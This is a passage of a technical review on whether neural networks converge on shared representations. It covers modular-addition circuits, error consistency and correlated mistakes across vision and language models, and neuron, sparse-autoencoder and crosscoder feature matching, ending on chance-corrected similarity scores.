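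They prove that a few frequencies are enough. In an idealized network that adds up m waves with random frequencies, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this requires 5 frequencies. A modulus a hundred times larger requires only 9. In experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

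First-layer neurons in all these architectures closely fit the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which is the evidence that the architectures share a procedure. But deeper layers of transformers also contain waves in a + b, the quantity that a clock computes, whereas MLPs can solve the task without them. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned input vectors also differ, using about n/2 frequencies instead of a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

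Their definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive. They acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so their claim of universality rests mostly on the finding that neurons follow waves.

A follow-up makes a more specific claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined all the first-layer neurons of a given frequency together. If a neuron's two waves have the same phase φ, then

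cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every such neuron is a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the pizza's summed vector, so together these neurons arrange the inputs in a disc. If the phases differ independently, four coordinates are needed and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in constant-attention networks and also in networks thought to be clocks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in these neurons. Across 703 networks of each architecture, the phases in the two kinds of transformer were distributed almost identically. Only an MLP that receives the two input vectors side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. They conclude that the pure clock does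 not arise in practice.

The first layers are therefore nearly the same, but the two kinds of transformer still differ. Both of Zhong and colleagues' measures gave different distributions for the two kinds, although neither measure separated every network. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the standard transformer to a single circle, its accuracy still did not depend on a − b, whereas a pure pizza's would. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in full-attention networks contain a clock-like term, and they describe attention there as a weak form of multiplication. Networks with full attention may therefore use mainly the pizza method, with some of the clock method.

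### The same algorithm with different representations

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They suggest that disagreements over universality come partly from mixing levels of description. A description may specify what a network computes, what procedure it uses, or how its parts carry out that procedure.

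The similarity measures used in the debate over convergence depend on details that the abstract algorithm does not specify. This dependence is easy to calculate for idealized networks that receive every pair of inputs once and use a single frequency.

| First representation | Second representation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Torus, same frequency | 0.71 |
| Pizza | Clock, same frequency | 0 |
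| Pizza | Pizza, different frequency | 0 |

Two networks that use exactly the same method at different frequencies score as completely dissimilar on CKA. With p = 59, there are 29 distinct frequencies. If two pizza networks each use three of these, chosen at random and weighted equally, their CKA averages only about 0.10.

Nearest neighbors also depend on the frequency. On a circle with frequency 1, the nearest neighbors of 0 are 1 and 58, while with frequency 17 they are 7 and 52. To make the two circles match, McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers, for instance by listing them in steps of 7. But relabeling changes which input is which, and CKA, RSA and mKNN all require the inputs to stay fixed. These networks can therefore share an algorithm even though the Platonic claim about distances and the Aristotelian claim about neighbors are both false for them.

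Such differences are unusually likely in modular addition. When the modulus p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor leaves the structure of the task unchanged, so no frequency is better than another and each network ends up with some by chance. Ordinary text has no such symmetry. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers, two kinds of recurrent network and even classical word embeddings all represent numbers with periodic features, mainly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Decimal notation presumably favors those periods. However, only some of the models arranged the features so that a linear classifier could read off a number's remainder, and whether they did depended partly on what the training data contained.

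## Do networks with equal accuracy make the same mistakes?

Unlike the modular-addition networks, most networks make mistakes, and comparing those mistakes can reveal differences between networks with equal accuracy. The comparison requires no access to weights or activations, so researchers can make it even for commercial models that return only answers.

### Correcting for chance

Accurate models agree often whether or not they have anything else in common, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this. The method considers only whether each model is right or wrong on each input. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of inputs:

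c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa for these right-or-wrong records:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of inputs on which the two models actually agree in this sense.

Two models with 80% accuracy would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of inputs. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Out of 1,000 inputs, each model gets 200 wrong, and they share 150 of these errors, compared with 40 expected by chance. If all their errors coincide, κ is 1. If none do, the models still agree on the 600 inputs that both get right, and κ is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32 = −0.25.

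*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows how to interpret κ when two models are equally accurate. A κ of 0.69 is what one would see if the second model copied the first model's result on 69% of inputs and responded independently on the rest. Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. Models with accuracies of 80% and 50% can agree on at most 70% of inputs, so κ can't exceed 0.4, even if the weaker model makes every mistake that the stronger one makes.

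### Convolutional networks and people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that the networks they tested made similar mistakes, though they note that equally accurate networks can use different strategies. They compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with ten people, using 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and the 1,280 cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did. The highest agreement score was 0.793, on line drawings, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect.

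Agreement between networks and people was much lower. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's error consistency with people averaged 0.068, compared with 0.331 between pairs of people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

Unequal accuracy explains much of this gap. Answers to cue-conflict images counted as correct if they matched the shape, which ResNet-50's did for 18% of images and people's did for about 78%. With accuracies that far apart, κ can't exceed about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The score is low mostly because the network classifies by texture and people classify by shape.

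Two networks can also have high error consistency while giving different wrong answers, because the measure counts any two wrong answers as agreement. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 each got at least three-quarters of the line drawings wrong, so their score of 0.793 mainly means that they recognized the same few drawings. The set of 160 images is also small. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for kappa can still be about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and they recommend at least 1,000. They also reanalyzed a later comparison of 52 vision models with people. People were still more consistent with one another than with the models, but each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbors in the ranking.

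*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found less agreement between networks when optimal linear classifiers made the decisions. Kappa averaged 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. The paper attributes the low consistency between people and networks in the 2020 study at least partly to their different accuracies. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer vision models and people on images unlike those in ordinary training sets.

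### Different training, different mistakes

The sixteen convolutional networks all learned from ImageNet. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared models whose training methods differed more. They collected 82 image models and limited most comparisons to those with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in random seed, in training settings such as the learning rate, in architecture, in objective, or in training dataset.

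The share of images that only one model in a pair got right grew from each kind of difference to the next, in the order just given, and was largest for models that differed in both objective and dataset. This share is not corrected for chance, but independent errors would give a share between 34% and 38% within that range of accuracies, so unequal accuracy can explain little of the increase.

CLIP did better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed from ResNet-50 only in architecture also had their own strengths, but these didn't correspond to particular groups of classes.

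When models fail on different images, combining their predictions raises accuracy. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images, and ALIGN, another image-text model, on 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also combined a model that scored 82.9% with weaker models that scored no higher than 77.4%, and the combination reached 86.7%.

Horia Mania and colleagues had earlier found that accurate classifiers rarely miss images that weaker ones get right, as one would expect if all models improved in the same way. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this result came from comparing models with very similar training. In their own study, they can't fully separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data, because the most dissimilar models tended to differ in both.

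Models trained almost identically can also diverge, but ordinary tests may not show it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. On 9,815 test examples similar to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, which implies an error consistency of at least about 0.73. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong on another 526, some of which arguably had incorrect labels.

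McCoy and colleagues then used examples in which the two sentences contain the same words but the first doesn't imply the second. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." The networks' accuracy on these swaps of subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets all of them wrong, but that shortcut usually works on the ordinary test.

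*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies, one that used syntax and another that treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. It also cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that the groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of good weights separated by worse ones.

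The copies all started from the same pretrained BERT, so they were not independently trained. They differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating the pretraining as well would produce more variation.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, even if they choose different options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

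More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, the fitted regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree 13.5 percentage points more often than two average ones. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds 5.0 points, a shared company adds 6.6, and a shared base architecture adds 7.6.

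Random choice is a low standard of comparison because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The leaderboards also include closely related models. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models that agree this often may not have been trained independently.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version of error consistency for multiple-choice tests. For each question, observed agreement is the sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option), the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. If q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and every question has m options, chance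 agreement is

c_exp = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(m − 1).

The rest of the formula is the same as for κ. For example, the two models with 80% accuracy have 150 errors in common on 1,000 questions. If each question has four options and each model is certain of its answer, the new score is 0.71 when they always choose the same wrong option on the questions they both miss. It is 0.42 when they do so only a third of the time, as chance would predict. Ordinary error consistency is 0.69 in both cases.

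Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger in models with instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, so this stage may account for some of the growing similarity.

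### Measurements from 2026

More recent studies also find substantial overlap in errors, but their results differ on whether it grows with capability. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and weaker open-weight ones was 0.07. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite pattern on 62 tasks. Deviations of the two best models, from the Claude and Gemini families, correlated at 0.12, while those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average.

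Whether two language models come from the same developer seems to have little effect on how similar their mistakes are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average error correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one, among 15 models from nine families. The correlations were only slightly higher for models from the same family, at 0.53 and 0.40. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike. Faulty reference answers were not the main cause of the correlation.

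Correlations can be higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. These figures also reflect the size and direction of errors, so they aren't directly comparable with kappa or with correlations between right-or-wrong records.

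Models whose responses differ more in meaning don't necessarily fail on different questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 703 pairs of models. Shared failure, corrected for chance, averaged 0.141 for the pairs whose responses were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those whose responses were furthest apart.

Comparing models two at a time can also fail to show whether a whole group shares an error. Suppose three models answer four questions. A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4. Each pair shares one error, the number expected by chance, so κ is 0 for every pair, even though all three models miss question 1. If C instead misses questions 2 and 3, κ is still 0 for every pair, but no question is missed by all three.

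Chen proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models fail together. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The count is small, and faulty reference answers could also make every model appear to miss the same problems.

### Similar representations, different answers

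Most of these studies measure only answers, but *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) also compared representations. Its main analysis used 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The models' accuracies ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%, so the analysis did not compare equally accurate models.

For each model, Usama and Chang found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. They treated this layer as the point of decision and compared the models' representations of the last token of the question. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the decision and 0.274 in those after it. It dropped by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. Usama and Chang conclude that language models converge on how they encode a question but not on how they answer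 it.

Overall, representations were also less similar on problems that more models solved. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. In the middle layers, it was 0.959 on problems that both models in a pair got wrong and 0.897 on those that both got right. One might expect the reverse if models converged on an accurate picture of the world. Mathematics followed that expected pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work similarly.

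The paper's baseline weakens the first half of its conclusion. Untrained versions of the models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. The CKA of 0.875 before the decision is close to what random weights produce, and may be due more to the transformer architecture than to what the models learned. The second half has a problem too, because the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision.

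Usama and Chang also tested whether models encode correctness in the same way. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. Usama and Chang interpret these results as evidence that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. But the probe beat guessing by only about 3 percentage points, so it is unclear how much information the models share.

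### What errors can prove

Shared errors don't prove shared representations, because some inputs are harder than others for almost any system. Suppose two models are each right on 95% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, and a quarter of the questions are hard. Each model is then 80% accurate. Even if their errors are independent within each group of questions, the models are both right or both wrong on 81.5% of all questions, and κ is 0.42. The same questions are hard for both models, but that could be because a photograph is blurry or a question is ambiguous. Incorrect labels also produce shared errors, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

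Two networks could give identical answers on every input and still use different methods, as with modular addition. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

Increasingly similar mistakes are also hard to use as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues claim that models converge on a statistical model of reality, but a mistake misrepresents reality. Two models may give the same false answer because both learned it from the same web pages. This convergence comes from the training data, and better models of the world should eventually stop making that mistake.

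If two networks answer the same question differently, and no random sampling is involved, they must differ somewhere, though possibly only in the final layer. The difference can also be tiny. Goel and colleagues point out that one model might give two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another 51% and 49%, so the models would choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost identical.

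Fitting new classifiers to representations is a fairer way to test them. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined some features from ResNet-50 with some from a second model, using no more in total than ResNet-50 has, and trained a linear classifier on them. It beat classifiers trained on all the features of either model alone. The advantage grew as the two models' training methods diverged, and was largest for ResNet-50 and CLIP. The researchers also counted how many features a combination needed to reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet, starting with the most diverse features.

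| How the second model differs from ResNet-50 | Features needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 2,304 |
| Training settings | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 1,392 |
| Training dataset | 512 |

This count also depends on how compactly the second model stores its information, so the higher accuracy of the combined features is better evidence that a linear classifier can get useful information from each representation that it can't get from the other. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that some training objective might produce a single representation containing everything useful in both, but none of the training methods they tested did.

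## How many features of one network have a counterpart in another?

The combined classifiers of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues show that two networks can differ in useful ways, but not which features one has and the other lacks. To identify those features, researchers look for a counterpart in one network to each feature of the other. The published share of features with a counterpart ranges from about 1% to more than 80%. Much of that range comes from how researchers define a feature and a match. Some of it comes from the tool they use to extract features, because retraining the tool can produce different features from the same network.

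### Matching neurons

Single neurons are the simplest features to compare. Researchers usually start by matching each neuron in one network with the neuron in the other whose activations correlate best with its own, as Li and colleagues did with AlexNet.

The most correlated neuron in the other network may still be a poor match, so researchers also require either that the correlation be at least some threshold, such as 0.5, or that the two neurons be each other's best match. Suppose network A has one neuron for commas and another for periods, while network B has a single neuron for all punctuation, which correlates at 0.6 with the comma neuron and 0.7 with the period neuron. Both of A's neurons have a counterpart under the 0.5 threshold, but only the period neuron has one under the mutual rule, because it is the better match for B's neuron. Amil Dravid and colleagues looked for mutual best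 matches among image networks in 2023 and called them Rosetta neurons.

An early large count for language models comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). It used five copies of GPT-2 medium, a transformer, that had different random seeds, and correlated their neurons over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by luck. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons, searched again, and subtracted the result:

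excess(i) = average over the other models of [best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture].

The mixtures carry essentially the same information as the neurons, so a high excess means that neuron i matches an individual neuron, not just an arbitrary direction in the layer.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. These "universal" neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond very strongly, and most have a clear interpretation. For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text.

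The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared copies of GPT-2 small two at a time and counted 11.3% of neurons as universal with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. They also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small could lose the roughly 94% of neurons that are not universal and predict text almost as well. That would be very surprising, and I would want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

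A neuron can also lack a counterpart because one network blends properties, such as size and furriness, in the same neuron, while the other tracks them with separate neurons. Language models seem to blend properties often, because they represent more properties than they have neurons. A low count of matching neurons is therefore weak evidence that the models differ in what they represent.

### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

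Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the blending. An encoder turns a representation h into a much longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping most entries of z at zero. Older versions encourage this sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the activations to the loss. In the newer TopK version, σ sets all but the k largest activations to zero. Each feature's column of W_dec, called its decoder vector, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

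Many researchers hoped that these features would be the ones the model uses. If so, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using autoencoders that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed.

The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them one to one and maximizes the average cosine similarity within pairs. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of features were shared on one layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per autoencoder, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

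The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. L1 autoencoders shared more features with each other than TopK autoencoders did.

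At least some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the feature would be active. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Both autoencoders were trained on the same model, so the mismatch came entirely from the autoencoders. A researcher who saw the same mismatch between two models could easily conclude that only one of them represents the feature.

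The training objective of an autoencoder also affects how repeatable its features are. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that standard L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds, but autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's final output did not. The features became similar again when the autoencoders also had to reproduce the activations in later layers. Similarly, the representations of the networks themselves vary more when the loss constrains them less.

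### Unstable features in stable subspaces

A feature that does not reappear in other autoencoders may still belong to a region of the representation that every autoencoder captures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

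On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95% of the time, and 8% to 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared at most 5% of the time. The 75% average is not comparable with the 30% for Llama, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and dictionary and ignored the encoder vectors.

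Removing stable features affected both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This held even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features, whose descriptions were more often about phrases and grammatical roles.

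Gerasimov and colleagues also examined the space that the unstable features span. The main directions of this space in one autoencoder accounted for a second autoencoder's unstable features almost as well as the second's own main directions did. They conclude that the autoencoders learn the same subspace but represent it with different axes.

They built a synthetic example to check that this can happen, with 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space. The first 80 point in unrelated directions, and the last 20 lie in a single plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the learned subspaces matched across seeds better than chance. With 20 directions in two dimensions, many different sets of features can reconstruct the data about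 equally well, and the seed determines which set an autoencoder learns.

The evidence is less clear for GPT-2 than for the synthetic model. The unstable features in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average vector, so some of the agreement between seeds is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

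With more training, the unstable share fell at first but leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of autoencoder had a larger effect, as these results for the same GPT-2 layer show.

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
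| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most repeatable autoencoder is also the least accurate, so there is no obviously correct type to use when counting the features that two models share. But stability does reflect something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many of the features still received convincing descriptions.

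### Comparing different language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features between pairs of models such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, or Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, with a range of roughly 10% to 30%.

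Lan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in the two models. For one pair of middle layers in the two Gemma-2 models, a form of canonical correlation analysis gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave 0.195. The two sets of features therefore line up fairly well when a linear map is allowed to stretch the space, but the distances between features agree only weakly. Both scores cover only the features that passed the filters.

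A crosscoder avoids matching features afterwards by learning one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a single activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. The relative lengths of these vectors indicate which model the feature belongs to:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, a value near 1 means that only A does, and a value near 0 means that only B does. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two independently trained models, a standard transformer and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Counting values between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, it found 18,940 shared features (82%), 3,226 specific to the standard model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

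That figure is probably too high. A feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model's, so training favors shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, confirmed this bias on synthetic data, where crosscoders learned features exclusive to one model later than shared ones. To counter it, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed the other model's decoder vectors there at zero.

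Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary in this way when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The features exclusive to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and those exclusive to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers on sensitive topics. These features are good candidates for real differences between the models because they correspond to differences in behavior. But the 5% was a setting they chose, not a measurement of how much the models differ, and their method also produced more false positives on synthetic data.

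In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders dedicated to a single model. Of the 128 most active features from each encoder on the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four models.

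Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement is a product of the training. The loss rewards feature activations from one model that can reconstruct the others, and the models share one selection of active features during training. A test with new models is more convincing. They froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture. The new encoder and decoder explained 97% as much variance as a dedicated autoencoder.

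The models may still use the shared features differently. Scores for how strongly each feature relates to a model's inputs and outputs correlated at only about 0.5 between models. But the result changes how to interpret the low counts from separate autoencoders, because two dictionaries can have few features in common even when a third would serve both models almost equally well.

### Checking the count against a single model

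To tell how many unmatched features are due to differences between the models, researchers also need to count the unmatched features between two autoencoders trained on the same model. These autoencoders should have the same type, size and amount of training as those in the main comparison, because all three affect how many features match.

As a control, Lan and colleagues compared autoencoders that they had trained themselves on Pythia-70m. Only 3% to 5% of pairs survived the filters, compared with the 20% typical of comparisons between different models. They attribute this to weaker autoencoders, which were trained on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion. The similarity of matching layers averaged 0.376 for two seeds on Pythia-70m and was 0.94 for two seeds on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Only about half of the pairs survived when they compared Gemma-1-2B with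 its fine-tuned version, which is not independently trained.

A rough correction is to divide the match rate between models by the match rate within one model. If 24% of features match between two models, and 30% match between two autoencoders trained on the same model, then the two models share an estimated 80% of their features. This assumes that shared features are no easier to recover than others. If they are easier to recover, 80% is too high.

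Crosscoders need a similar control because they can mistake shared features for exclusive ones, and exclusive features for shared ones. For example, an L1 penalty can shrink one of a shared feature's two decoder vectors more than the other, which makes the feature look exclusive. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, therefore trains a second crosscoder on data with no systematic difference between the conditions. It counts a difference as real only if the main crosscoder finds at least twice as many exclusive features as the control.

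Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba included the right kind of baseline, in which only the autoencoder's training run differed. The correlation in that baseline fell short of perfect by nearly three-quarters as much as the correlation between the two architectures did. An average over thousands of features can still hide a small number that exist in only one model, such as the political features in Qwen and Llama.

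## Does the reported convergence survive correction for chance?

Similarity scores can show some similarity between unrelated representations by chance. If this chance similarity is higher for larger models, a score can rise with model size even if the models' representations are not converging. Gröger and colleagues argue that this happened with CKA and correct for it with a procedure called null calibration. Their corrected scores are the basis of the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and two studies from the autumn of 2026 dispute how to interpret them.

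### Why unrelated representations score above zero

Suppose two networks each assign d random numbers to every input, independently of each other. If d is large compared with the number of inputs n, each input has a large inner product with itself and a much smaller one with any other input. The diagonal then dominates both tables of inner products, so the tables look alike although the networks have nothing in common. For independent Gaussian numbers, the result is roughly

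CKA ≈ d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 neurons, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096.

The same inflation affects networks that really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a Gaussian model where two networks share part of their signal, CKA on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the networks get wider, whatever its true value. They also compared real vision models that differed only in width, and the size of the correction grew with the models' combined width (r = 0.88).

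Real networks don't spread their activity evenly over all their neurons, so width alone overstates the problem. Shi and colleagues use an exact formula for the average CKA when the inputs of one model are randomly shuffled:

chance CKA = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1), where PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Here the λ are the variances along a representation's principal directions. The participation ratio (PR) measures the representation's effective dimension, which is 100 if the variance is spread equally over 100 directions and close to 1 if one direction holds almost all of it. Two layers with effective dimensions of 100 and 225 have a chance CKA of 150/1,023, or about 0.15.

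The chance level is simpler to calculate for mKNN. If the second model's k neighbors are unrelated to the first's, each of the first model's neighbors has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, regardless of the models' widths. RSA also has a chance level near zero.

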